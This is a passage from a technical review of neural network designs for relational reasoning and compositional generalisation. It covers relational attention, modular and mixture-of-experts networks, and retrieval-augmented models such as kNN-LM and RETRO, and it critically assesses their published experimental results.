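In the "dog, cat, dog" example, with products of 1 and 0 and no softmax, the three outputs are s₁ + s₃, s₂ and s₁ + s₃. "Plane, car, plane" gives the same outputs, while "plane, car, car" gives s₁, s₂ + s₃ and s₂ + s₃. At the first position, ordinary attention would instead output twice the value for "dog" in the first sequence and twice the value for "plane" in the second.

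Symbols can also represent an item's distance from the receiving position, or the model can select them from a small learned library according to the item's features. The library lets a symbol represent a role in the sequence, but it weakens the bottleneck because content affects which symbol an item gets.

### Data efficiency and new objects

The main test of the Abstractor was sorting. Altabaa and colleagues created 48 objects, each a random vector of 12 numbers, and gave them a hidden order. The model received ten objects and had to output their positions in sorted order. The researchers varied the training set from 100 to 3,000 sequences, with ten runs at each size.

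The Abstractor model had about 387,000 parameters and learned from far fewer sequences than a standard transformer with 470,000. It also beat a control model with the same number of parameters but ordinary cross-attention instead of relational cross-attention. This comparison is good evidence that the gain comes from attention carrying relations instead of content. However, the test sequences rearranged the same 48 objects used in training, so the result shows data efficiency but not success on unseen objects.

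A sorting task could hardly test a model on unseen objects, because a random vector contains no information about where a new object belongs in the order. A sameness task can, because whether two new objects match depends only on those two objects.

A second experiment tested new combinations of known objects. There were 64 objects in a hidden order, and the models trained on half of the 4,096 possible pairs. To judge pairs they had not seen, they had to use the fact that if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. The Abstractor learned to do this. A plain feed-forward network failed completely, and so did CoRelNet, a simpler relational design that passes a table of comparisons straight to a feed-forward network. CoRelNet succeeded once it had separate encoders for the two sides of a comparison, which an order relation requires.

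Altabaa and colleagues came closest to testing new objects when they distorted the 48 vectors after training, by adding noise or applying a random linear map. The Abstractor's sorting accuracy held up better than the transformer's. Altabaa and colleagues note that random maps roughly preserve inner products between vectors in high dimensions. But these vectors had only 12 dimensions, and the model compares them through learned projections, which a random map can disrupt. The experiment is therefore better evidence of robustness to distortion than of the ability to handle new objects.

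The Abstractor also benefited from earlier training on a related task. Training first on 3,000 sequences with a partly different order made the Abstractor learn the original order considerably faster but did not help the transformer.

In the card game SET, three cards form a set if each of four attributes, such as colour, is either the same on all three or different on all three. The Abstractor learned to recognise sets from images with fewer examples than CoRelNet and two other baselines. Its performance came fairly close to that of a network given the correct same-or-different comparisons directly. But all the image models used an encoder already trained to identify the four attributes, so the experiment did not test whether a model could discover which features to compare.

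### When the answer depends on content

A strict bottleneck fails when the answer is content. If the question is which animal appears twice in "dog, cat, dog", the symbols s₁ and s₃ identify the right positions, but the word "dog" is no longer available. The sorting task avoids this problem by asking for positions. A two-step factual question still has it, because the model needs the name John Lennon, not just a match, to look up his spouse.

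For such tasks, Altabaa and colleagues let the decoder attend to both an Abstractor and an ordinary encoder. They tested this model on five kinds of mathematics problem, with two million training examples of each. It was consistently more accurate than an ordinary transformer, including one widened to about the same number of parameters.

Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, instead mix the two kinds of attention within each layer. In their Dual Attention Transformer, some heads are ordinary and the rest are relational. A relational head computes

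outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (W_r r(xᵢ, xⱼ) + W_s sⱼ).

The weights αᵢⱼ come from softmax, as in an ordinary head, and W_r and W_s are learned matrices. The relation r(xᵢ, xⱼ) is a list of comparisons, each a product of its own query and key. The Dual Attention Transformer selects an item and describes the relation to it separately, whereas the Abstractor uses a single number for both. For example, a head could select a verb's subject by position and then compare the two words to check whether both are plural.

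The layer joins the outputs of all its heads, so the designer sets the balance between ordinary and relational attention by choosing how many heads of each kind to include. With six ordinary heads and two relational ones, three quarters of the combined vector comes from ordinary attention.

Even if every head is relational, the residual stream in this design still carries each item's own features to later layers, so the design is not a bottleneck in Webb and colleagues' sense. It may make a relational solution easier to learn, but the model can still use a shortcut based on content.

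### Mixed heads on synthetic tasks

Altabaa and Lafferty first used Relational Games, a set of tasks in which a model must determine whether a certain relationship holds among shapes in a small grid. In the hardest task, the model must determine whether two rows of three shapes follow the same pattern, such as ABA. Two relational layers can do this, the first by comparing the shapes within each row and the second by comparing the results.

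The researchers used 250 to 2,500 training images for the four easier tasks and 5,000 to 25,000 for the hardest, with five runs at each size. All the models had two layers, and the baselines included wider transformers with more parameters. The Dual Attention Transformer needed fewer images than the transformers, especially on the hardest task. A version with only relational heads did slightly better than one with both kinds, and CoRelNet, which has a strict bottleneck, did slightly better still. The extra flexibility therefore slightly reduced performance on tasks that depend only on relations. The training and test images came from the same data set, so these were again tests of data efficiency.

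They also trained the model on mathematics problems similar to those used for the Abstractor. The table gives the percentage of characters predicted correctly, averaged over five runs, for four tasks. The transformers are wider so that they have at least as many parameters as the model.

| Task | Dual attention, 2 layers (783,000 parameters) | Transformer, 2 layers (871,000) | Dual attention, 4 layers (1.43 million) | Transformer, 4 layers (1.7 million) |
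|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving linear equations | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.1% | 53.2% |
| Expanding polynomials | 77.8% | 74.1% | 91.4% | 89.2% |
| Adding polynomials | 85.6% | 84.5% | 88.7% | 87.6% |
| Differentiating functions | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The 20-point gap on linear equations is probably misleading. The transformer got worse as it gained layers, which suggests the deeper baselines trained badly. The other gains are at most 3.7 points. They are hard to attribute to relational reasoning, since the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems and the researchers did not examine how the models solved them.

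A similar advantage appeared in image classification, a less obviously relational task. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, a model with relational attention and 6.0 million parameters reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for a standard model with 7.1 million.

### Mixed heads in language models

Altabaa and Lafferty trained language models of three sizes on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives their perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

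| Standard transformer | Dual Attention Transformer | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16.94 (353 million parameters) | 16.09 (343 million) | 5.0% |
| 14.65 (757 million) | 14.31 (734 million) | 2.3% |
| 13.63 (1.31 billion) | 13.43 (1.27 billion) | 1.5% |

The new design performed better at every size with slightly fewer parameters, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. It also ran more slowly because it could not use the optimised software available for standard attention, so the comparison does not show that it would perform better given the same training time.

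In the smallest model, the researchers found strong comparisons between words with related meanings, such as "model" and "machine". This is evidence of what the heads represent, but the researchers did not use causal interventions to check whether the model's predictions depend on those representations.

The type of relational head seemed to matter. When Altabaa and Lafferty put the Abstractor's simpler heads into a small language model trained on children's stories, the model did no better than a standard transformer.

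Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, found the opposite. They trained models with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer on 10 million words of text, including speech to children, and tested them on BLiMP, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The best model with the Abstractor's heads, three in each layer, averaged 70.7% over three runs, while the best standard transformer averaged 68.2%. The gains were largest in structural areas such as subject-verb agreement.

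The two models also differed in their initial weights and the activation function of their feed-forward layers. The activation function is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a model with Altabaa and Lafferty's full relational heads and the standard model's activation function reached 70.0%, compared with 67.8% for the corresponding standard transformer.

The study also used COMPS, a benchmark that comes closer than BLiMP to testing whether a model can apply a relation to words it has never seen. Some of its questions use invented words. For instance, a model has to infer that a "wug" can fly if a wug is a robin. The relational model scored 52.4% on COMPS and the standard one 52.1%, when guessing would get 50%. The relational model had learned better grammar from the same amount of text, but this did not bring a clear gain on COMPS.

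Brasoveanu and colleagues also varied the balance between the two kinds of head, which provides the most direct evidence of what is lost by giving up content.

| Ordinary heads | Relational heads | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 69.7% |
| 9 | 3 | 69.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 69.2% |
| 6 | 6 | 70.3% |
| 4 | 8 | 69.2% |
| 3 | 9 | 68.2% |
| 1 | 11 | 68.2% |

Accuracy was highest with an even split between relational and ordinary heads, and lowest when at least three quarters of the heads were relational. Because there were always 12 heads, the drop in accuracy could come from too many relational heads or too few ordinary ones. Brasoveanu and colleagues conclude that having some relational heads matters more than having many. Testing a model with 12 ordinary heads and otherwise identical settings would have made that conclusion firmer, since one relational head did nearly as well as six.

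With 100 million words of training text, the full relational heads did better than the Abstractor's on six of seven benchmarks, but each was run only once. In another pair of models, the one with full relational heads became unstable during training and ended near chance on several benchmarks, while the one with the simpler heads trained normally.

### Attention as a hypernetwork

Relations can also determine what a model does to content, rather than replace that content. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary multi-head attention already works this way. A hypernetwork is a network whose output sets the weights of another network.

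Let aʰᵢⱼ be the attention weight of head h between positions i and j, V_h the head's value matrix, and O_h the matrix that maps its result back to the residual stream. The usual formula adds up the positions within each head and then adds up the heads. Reversing the order gives the same result:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ (Σₕ aʰᵢⱼ OₕVₕ) xⱼ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ.

Each pair of positions has its own matrix Wᵢⱼ, which transforms the content of xⱼ. The pair's attention weights across the heads form a short code that specifies this matrix. With two heads, the code (1, 0) applies the first head's operation, (0, 1) applies the second's, and (½, ½) averages their results. All pairs share the same few operations, which could encourage a model to reuse them in new combinations.

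In ordinary attention, the operation Wᵢⱼ is linear, so combining heads can only add up their separate results. Schug and colleagues made it nonlinear:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ (Σₕ aʰᵢⱼ Oₕ) ReLU(Σₕ aʰᵢⱼ Vₕxⱼ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They also rescale the attention weights across heads instead of across positions. The new layer, called HYLA, can compute functions that no linear operation can, such as the smaller of two numbers: min(x, y) = y − ReLU(y − x). It needs no extra parameters, but it does need more computation, because it calculates a new intermediate vector for every pair of positions, while ordinary attention calculates one value per position and reuses it.

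The researchers first tested HYLA on fuzzy logic, in which "and" means the smaller of two numbers, "or" the larger, and "not x" means 1 − x. In each problem, the model received examples of an unknown function and had to predict the function's value on a new input. The functions combined several terms. Every term appeared in training, but some combinations did not.

With enough examples in the input, all the models could solve these problems. As the researchers withheld more combinations, HYLA's accuracy fell less than that of standard attention or of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The differences were small on familiar combinations. The gain required both the nonlinearity and the new scaling. HYLA improved the recombination of known operations, but no model could handle functions made of terms missing from training.

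Schug and colleagues could also identify a function's terms from the code formed by the attention weights across the heads, even for combinations of terms withheld from training. This suggests that the model reuses the same codes in new problems, although it may not rely on a code just because researchers can read it.

Their second test was a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of shapes by working out its rules. Each of the nine panels contains four numbers from 0 to 7, and each of the four follows one of eight rules along every row. Under addition modulo 8, for example, a row that starts with 5 and 6 ends with 3. The model receives eight panels and predicts the ninth, so it must find all four rules and apply them to the last row.

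The researchers trained models on roughly 10 to 40 million problems and tested them on rule combinations that were left out of training. HYLA improved generalisation to these combinations. Transformers with ordinary attention also learned to generalise when they were larger and trained on more problems, so the nonlinear layer is not necessary for this task.

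## Networks divided into modules

A HYLA layer blends a few shared operations according to its attention weights. A modular network keeps its operations further apart. It has several modules, which are smaller networks with their own weights, and a router that sets how much each module contributes:

y = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + … + p_M y_M.

Here yₘ is the output of module m and pₘ is the weight it receives from the router. The weights add up to 1.

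If each module learns one reusable operation and the router always picks the right module, the network can perform new combinations of operations without further learning. For example, ten operations allow 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 different three-step calculations, but a network needs only ten modules to perform them all. The difficulty is getting training to divide the work this way.

### How routing can go wrong

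Suppose a network with two modules has to add or multiply two numbers. The questions come in English or French, but the training data contain multiplications only in English. At least three ways of routing the questions to the modules can fit these data.

| Question | Routing by operation | Collapse | Routing by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, English | Module 1 | Module 1 | Module 1 |
| Addition, French | Module 1 | Module 1 | Module 2 |
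| Multiplication, English | Module 2 | Module 1 | Module 1 |
| Multiplication, French (unseen) | Module 2 | Module 1 | Module 2 |

Routing by operation sends the unseen question to a module that can already multiply. This works if earlier layers have turned the words into a form that doesn't depend on the language.

In the second case, called collapse, the router sends nothing to module 2, so the network is in effect an ordinary one with half the capacity. It might still answer the French question, but its division into modules would not be the reason. Collapse tends to reinforce itself, because a module that the router selects more often gets more training and so becomes the better choice.

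Routing by language uses both modules, but it is a shortcut solution. Module 2, which receives the French inputs, has been trained only on addition, so it fails on French multiplication.

### Learned and given routing

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured how close training comes to the right division. They used synthetic data in which they knew the correct rule for every example. In the simplest version, the input is two numbers and a label c that names one of R rules, and the correct output is

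y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

with different coefficients for each rule. In the version for attention, each rule determines how a token searches for two other tokens, which values it retrieves from them and how it combines those values. Following such a rule is a form of structured retrieval.

They compared four designs with roughly equal numbers of parameters. The modular designs had one module per rule.

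- **Monolithic:** a single network receives the numbers and the rule label.
- **Modular:** each module produces an output and a confidence score, and the scores set the weights.
- **Modular-op:** the router receives only the rule label, so it can't split inputs by anything else.
- **GT-Modular** ("ground truth"): the researchers assign each rule to its own module.

A large enough monolithic network can compute anything the other three can, so any advantage of modules would have to come from their inductive bias.

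One measure of collapse is 1 − R × (share of inputs handled by the least-used module), where R is the number of modules. With four modules, it is 0 if each handles a quarter of the inputs and 1 if any module handles none. One measure of specialisation is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between module and rule, or how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. This is 0 if every rule has its own module and 1 if the choice is unrelated to the rule. A good network scores low on both. If all four kinds of question in the example above were equally common, routing by language would score 0 for collapse, the best possible, and 1 for specialisation, the worst possible.

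Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on 2 to 32 rules. The networks with given routing did best in most comparisons and learned faster. Those with learned routing generally beat the monolithic networks, but often only by a small margin. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew, although good specialisation helped most when there were many rules. With few rules, the monolithic networks often did as well or better.

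Giving the router only the rule label, which was exactly the information it needed, reduced collapse and slightly improved specialisation. A large gap remained, and training still did not match modules to rules one to one.

The out-of-distribution tests used inputs with a wider spread or longer sequences. They did not withhold combinations of rules, so they don't show whether specialised modules lead to systematic generalisation. Mittal and colleagues also used generic training settings, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

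### When a module can specialise

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, studied linear networks, for which they could derive the whole course of training. One of their data sets has eight objects, each with its own identity label and three features (size, shape and colour) that each take one of two values. The network has to output a memorised behaviour unique to each object, as well as turns that depend only on the three features.

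A network can work out the turns from the features or from the identity labels. Both methods fit the training data, but the feature-based one needs only three suitable examples, while the label-based one needs all eight objects. By the paper's calculation, three objects picked at random have a 57% chance of being enough to determine the feature-based rule, and four have a 91% chance.

A dense network, in which all inputs and outputs share a hidden layer, provably never learns to compute the turns from the features alone. This holds for every data set in the family studied if training starts from small random weights. An object's features and its identity label always appear together, so gradient descent strengthens the connections from both.

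"Never" refers to a strict standard, and the dependence on identity can be small. For n features and k copies of an identity label of strength r, their formulas imply that a fully trained network draws this share of each turn from the labels:

kr² / (2ⁿ + kr²).

With three features and one label of strength 1, the share is 1/9. With three copies of the label, it is 3/11.

Even when the turns and the memorised behaviours have separate modules, the module for turns still receives and uses the identity labels. The network becomes fully systematic only if the designer also splits the inputs, so that this module receives only the features. The proof therefore supports using modules when someone already knows which inputs matter, but it doesn't show how a router could learn this.

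Jarvis and colleagues describe how the same problem could arise with photographs. A module meant to recognise red might learn to recognise Ferraris if many of the red things in its training images were Ferraris. Specialisation therefore also depends on which combinations the training data cover.

One test of the idea used a nonlinear network that reads three handwritten digits side by side. The network has to name each digit and also pick the whole number from 1,000 options. When the two tasks shared layers, learning the whole numbers interfered with learning the digits. When each task had its own layers, the part that named single digits generalised well. Only the outputs were split, and both parts received the full image. Perfect separation may therefore matter less when the input has no explicit identity label.

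### How many examples modules need

Modules could also reduce the training data a network needs. Suppose a task depends on six numbers, and ten values of each are enough to cover its range. A grid over all combinations has 10⁶ points. If the answer is a sum of six functions, each depending on one number, there are about 60 values to learn.

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, developed this argument into a theory. In their model, the number of examples a monolithic network needs grows exponentially with the task's dimension, which is the number of independent ways its inputs vary. The number a modular network needs doesn't depend on the dimension. The result assumes that the task is a sum of parts, that the network has the same structure, and that each module receives only a low-dimensional summary of the input. The theory also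 treats a network's output as a linear function of its parameters.

In practice, each module has to find the right summary. On a task made of sine waves, an ordinary modular network with random starting weights did worse than a monolithic one. Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a search before normal training. For each module, it looks for a direction in the input space that minimises

yᵀK⁻¹y,

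where y lists the training answers and K records how similar each pair of inputs looks along that direction. The quantity measures how large the weights must be to fit the answers. Take two inputs with answers 1 and −1. If their similarity is s, the cost is 2/(1 − s), which is 2 when they look unrelated and 20 when s = 0.9. A direction that makes inputs with different answers look alike is therefore expensive.

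The search found directions close to the true ones on the sine-wave task, and the resulting network needed fewer examples than either alternative. However, the number of examples it needed still grew with the dimension, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks.

They also joined six small photographs into one input and had the networks classify each one. The table gives the share of photographs classified correctly; guessing would get 10%.

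| Network | Ordinary test | Test on unseen class combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 42.9% | 42.6% |
| Modular, random starting weights | 45.7% | 45.3% |
| Modular, with the search | 50.5% | 49.9% |

The search helped, but all the networks were almost as accurate on unseen combinations as on seen ones, so the gain seems to come from recognising single photographs better rather than recombining them better. The modules also shared one set of weights, which suits a task that repeats the same operation six times, so the separation into modules can't fully explain why the modular networks outperformed the monolithic one.

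### Modules that emerge from noise

Researchers can change the training process so that a dense network separates into modules, instead of searching for the modules' inputs before training. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) did this in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, with noise modelled on that of biological neurons, whose firing varies more when they are more active. Their network had to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input.

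A standard network solves the task by mixing the inputs and later cancelling out the irrelevant ones. The researchers added random noise to each unit, with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the unit's activity. With α = 0, the noise had the same variance in every unit and the network stayed mixed. With α = 1 or 2, it separated into four modules. Noise prevents irrelevant inputs from cancelling exactly, so a network that never mixes them makes smaller errors.

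A fixed penalty had the same effect without noise. It sums, over all connections, the squared weight times |h|^α for the unit the connection comes from. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not produce modules.

The penalty doesn't reduce the amount of training data needed. The network needs several examples close together to learn that an output is independent of an input, and such clusters become rare as dimensions are added. The number of examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of inputs. This is consistent with the theory of Boopathy and colleagues, in which modular networks need less data because the modules are assumed to have a suitable structure already.

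Qian and colleagues then built the modules in from the start. The networks had to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)).

The networks were trained on pairs of inputs with the same sign and tested on pairs with opposite signs. A network that processed each input separately before combining them usually did almost as well on the test as in training. A fully connected network did much worse.

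In about two or three of 20 runs, however, the modular network learned a shortcut. In its simplest form, each module outputs x² for a positive input and −x² for a negative one, and the later layers ignore the sign of the sum. This gives the correct answer when both inputs have the same sign. For inputs of 0.5 and −0.5, the two outputs cancel, so the network outputs 1 when the correct value is about 0.37. Modules can therefore learn the wrong operation even when they receive exactly the right inputs. The researchers excluded such outliers from their averages by dropping the five highest and five lowest losses.

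### What experts in language models specialise in

These experiments used small networks and tasks with known parts. In mixture-of-experts language models, designers use modules mainly for efficiency, because each token activates only a fraction of the parameters. A layer computes

y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ its routing weight, which is zero for every expert the router doesn't select. One Qwen model has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Training often includes a load-balancing term that rewards the router for spreading tokens across experts. This counteracts collapse, but experts can be equally busy without each having a distinct operation. Each layer also usually has its own experts, so an operation in an early expert is not available to later layers unless the model loops.

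Researchers disagree about how far these experts specialise. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined three models on exam questions from nine subject areas and compared the most heavily used experts for each area. They measured the overlap between sets by dividing the number of shared experts by the number of distinct experts across both sets. The average was about 0.87. For comparison, two sets of eight that share seven experts score 0.78, and identical sets score 1. Wang, Xu and colleagues call the recurring group a "standing committee" and suggest that it handles reasoning structure and syntax, while other experts provide subject knowledge. This differs from collapse because several experts are active and useful. However, they normally recorded routing only at the last token of a question, and that token may be much the same in every subject.

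In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks. They had a language model write a description of each of several hundred experts, based on the texts on which that expert was most active. One expert promotes closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another promotes the endings of chemical names.

To check the descriptions, the researchers wrote new sentences that should activate a given expert. For example, an expert that completes idioms should respond at the second "the" in "the elephant in the room" and raise the score of "room". In most cases, the target expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the descriptions apply to new text. But the researchers calculated each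 expert's contribution without removing or changing the expert, so the test is weaker than a causal intervention.

Herbst and colleagues also found that the words promoted by late-layer experts differed more from the layer's average when the vocabulary was sorted into 5,000 narrow groups than into ten broad ones. They take this as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. However, splitting broad groups into smaller ones tends to raise such a score anyway, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the tests on new sentences.

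Some of the disagreement may come from treating the expert as the unit of specialisation. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much single neurons inside the experts contributed, using text on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and code. In each layer, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most for each kind of text. Across six models, two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons and samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected from random selection.

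The neurons for a given subject were spread unevenly over experts that also served other subjects. On average, 13–23% of experts had a disproportionate share of the neurons specific to a given kind of text, and together these experts held 66–83% of those neurons. Routers also sent more of that text to these experts.

The format of the text mattered too. Within the same subject, multiple-choice questions and free text shared only about 35% of their top neurons, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%. The strong overlap that Wang and colleagues found across subjects could therefore be partly due to all their exam questions being multiple-choice.

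Experts can also divide by language, as in the example of French multiplication. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared the routing of Hebrew and English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts had a measurable preference for one language, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. A model needs different words and grammar for each language, so such a preference is not in itself a fault. It would be a fault if an operation learned in English were unavailable in Hebrew, but routing weights alone can't show whether this happens.

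None of these four studies tests generalisation to new combinations. An expert or a group of neurons can be specific to medicine because it stores medical facts, without performing an operation that the model can reuse elsewhere. Some newer designs move some of this fact storage to lookup tables.

### Reusing experts in robots

The closest tests of recombination come from robotics. *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (2026) examined a model that turns images and instructions into movements. The router selected the same expert in tasks with a stove, a drawer and a microwave, and three experts together covered approaching an object, moving it and letting go. These examples suggest reusable skills, although the researchers chose them as illustrations. Load balancing prevented collapse onto one expert, but 6 of the 16 experts were largely unused.

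*Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested reuse more directly. The researchers trained a model on one set of tasks and froze its experts. They then taught it new, longer tasks by retraining only the router and a component that predicts which skill is needed. For comparison, they adapted the attention weights of another mixture-of-experts model, using the same number of trainable parameters. With one, five or ten demonstrations per task, the first model beat the second by an average of 31.5 percentage points.

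The frozen experts must have contained skills useful for the new tasks. But the two models differed in more than their routing, so the size of the gap doesn't measure the value of reusable experts alone. The router also had to learn each new combination from demonstrations, whereas an ideal modular network would need none.

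## Retrieval from an external store

A mixture of experts spreads its facts over many neurons, which makes a single fact hard to read or delete. Other designs keep facts in a separate store, where the transformer can look them up. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang et al., 2026) calls such a store explicit memory, meaning a distinct component with its own means of addressing and retrieving its contents. That definition also includes mixtures of experts, but this section covers only stores made up of individual entries.

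To answer "Who was the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" from such a store, a model needs the store to contain the facts that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. The model must pick those entries out of millions of others about songs and marriages, and it must use the first result, Lennon, as the key for the second lookup. A store by itself provides only the facts, so the model can still use a shortcut solution when it selects entries or links the lookups, for example by picking an entry because its wording resembles the question.

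### kNN-LM

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) attached a store to an already trained language model. They ran the model over a body of text and saved one entry per token. Each entry's key is a vector from the model's last layer that represents the preceding text, and its value is the token that came next. They called the resulting model kNN-LM, short for "k-nearest-neighbour language model".

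To predict the next token, the model finds the k stored contexts closest to the current one. A neighbour at distance dᵢ gets the weight exp(−dᵢ), and each possible token y gets the share of the weight that belongs to neighbours it followed:

p_kNN(y) = Σ exp(−dᵢ) over neighbours followed by y / Σ exp(−dᵢ) over all neighbours.

The final prediction mixes this with the model's own:

p(y) = λ p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y).

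Suppose the text so far is "*Imagine* is a song by John", and the three nearest contexts continue with "Lennon" at distance 1, "Denver" at distance 2 and "Lennon" at distance 3. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so p_kNN is 0.76 for "Lennon" and 0.24 for "Denver". If the model alone gives "Lennon" a probability of 0.20 and λ is 0.25, the mixed probability of "Lennon" is 0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.34.

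On WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, the store reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, although it contained only the text the model had already trained on. A larger store could also replace some training. A model trained on 100 million tokens reached 13.73 with a store of 3 billion tokens, while the same design trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17.

Some of the successes look like retrieved facts. When a sentence about a singer's role broke off after "Bizet's", the model alone gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.17, and the neighbours gave it 0.62. The closest neighbour came from a differently worded sentence about the composer Gustav Mahler. Other successes look like copying, as in a passage about the Gallipoli campaign where nearly all the weight fell on a training passage with almost the same words.

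Khandelwal and colleagues showed that the store did more than match short phrases. When they replaced it with a model that counts word sequences, perplexity improved by only about 0.2 points. A transformer that had memorised the whole training set improved it by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store on the same validation data. Keeping the entries outside the weights let the model memorise the text without degrading its representation of which contexts are similar.

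Later work weakens the perplexity gain as evidence of factual lookup. According to *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), combining two of the model's own internal representations recovers 55% of the gain without retrieval. Khandelwal and colleagues had suggested that the store helps most with rare patterns, but *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) reports that it worsens predictions of rare tokens. That analysis covers single tokens, many of which are pieces of words, so it doesn't show whether the store helps with rare facts.

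### RETRO

kNN-LM stores a long vector for every token, which takes about 15 terabytes for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, stored passages instead and needed 215 gigabytes for the same text. Their design, RETRO, also lets the network process what it retrieves before it makes a prediction:

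1. It splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. Each database entry contains a chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. A frozen copy of BERT computes the key.
2. When the model finishes a chunk, it retrieves the entries whose keys are closest to that chunk. In training it retrieves two.
3. A small encoder turns the retrieved passages into vectors.
4. While the model writes the next chunk, some of its layers read these vectors through cross-attention. The queries come from the text being written, and the keys and values come from the retrieved passages.

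In kNN-LM, retrieval affects only the final probabilities. In RETRO, a retrieved name enters the residual stream, where later layers can work with it.

With a database of about 2 trillion tokens, RETRO performed comparably to GPT-3 on the Pile, a broad collection of text, with 25 times fewer parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, a fine-tuned RETRO answered 45.5% correctly, compared with 30.4% for a similar-sized model without retrieval. The passages for this test came from a separate retriever trained for question answering. Another design that read retrieved passages had already reached 54.7%, and Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that RETRO did not rely enough on its encoder's output.

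Some of RETRO's advantage on ordinary text came from test passages that also appeared in the database. When Borgeaud and colleagues looked at test chunks that shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with their nearest neighbours, retrieval still helped. They concluded that RETRO could both copy retrieved text and generalise from it.

### How much of RETRO's gain is copying

In *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) suspected that even these chunks allowed copying, because a run of a few tokens can contain a name or a date. They rebuilt RETRO with 425 million parameters and sorted single tokens, rather than whole chunks, by overlap.

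A token's overlap is the number of tokens in the longest run of text that ends at that token and also appears in a retrieved passage. Suppose the model is writing "a hit by John Lennon" and a retrieved passage contains "a song by John Lennon". If each word is one token, "Lennon" has an overlap of 3, because "by John Lennon" appears in the passage but "hit by John Lennon" does not.

Retrieval reduced the overall loss by 11%, with the largest reduction on computer code (42%) and the smallest on Wikipedia (3%). Almost all of the overall reduction came from overlapping tokens. At an overlap of 5, the loss was 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap. Tokens that appear in several places may be easier to predict anyway, so Norlund and colleagues also compared the loss on each token with and without retrieval. For tokens with no overlap, the improvements and setbacks nearly cancelled out, leaving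 predictions slightly worse on average.

This undermines the conclusion that Borgeaud and colleagues drew from chunks with little overlap, although the replication was small, using about 2.5% as much text as the original. Norlund and colleagues also had no separately trained model without retrieval, so they used RETRO with its cross-attention layers removed as the baseline. In the original study, the two baselines performed almost identically.

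If a retrieved passage names the performer of *Imagine*, the model is right to copy "John Lennon". Copying becomes a shortcut if the model copies the name only because the preceding words match, and would do the same from a passage about another song. Norlund and colleagues did not test this, for instance by changing a passage's subject but keeping its wording. Their result shows that RETRO's lower loss comes mostly from having the right words in the retrieved passages, but not how the model chooses among them.

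Two later studies support the importance of overlap. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) finds that RETRO's gain on a chunk correlates more strongly with the number of tokens the chunk shares with its retrieved text (0.49) than with their similarity of meaning, as measured by a sentence-embedding model (0.33).

In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added RETRO's layers to a GPT model with 345 million parameters and trained ten versions, each with a different limit on how many tokens a chunk could share with its neighbours. All versions received ordinary neighbours at test time. Versions limited to fewer than 32 shared tokens hardly learned to use retrieval. Those with higher limits all reached about the same low perplexity, generally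 sooner when trained with more overlap. Scores on Natural Questions followed the same pattern.

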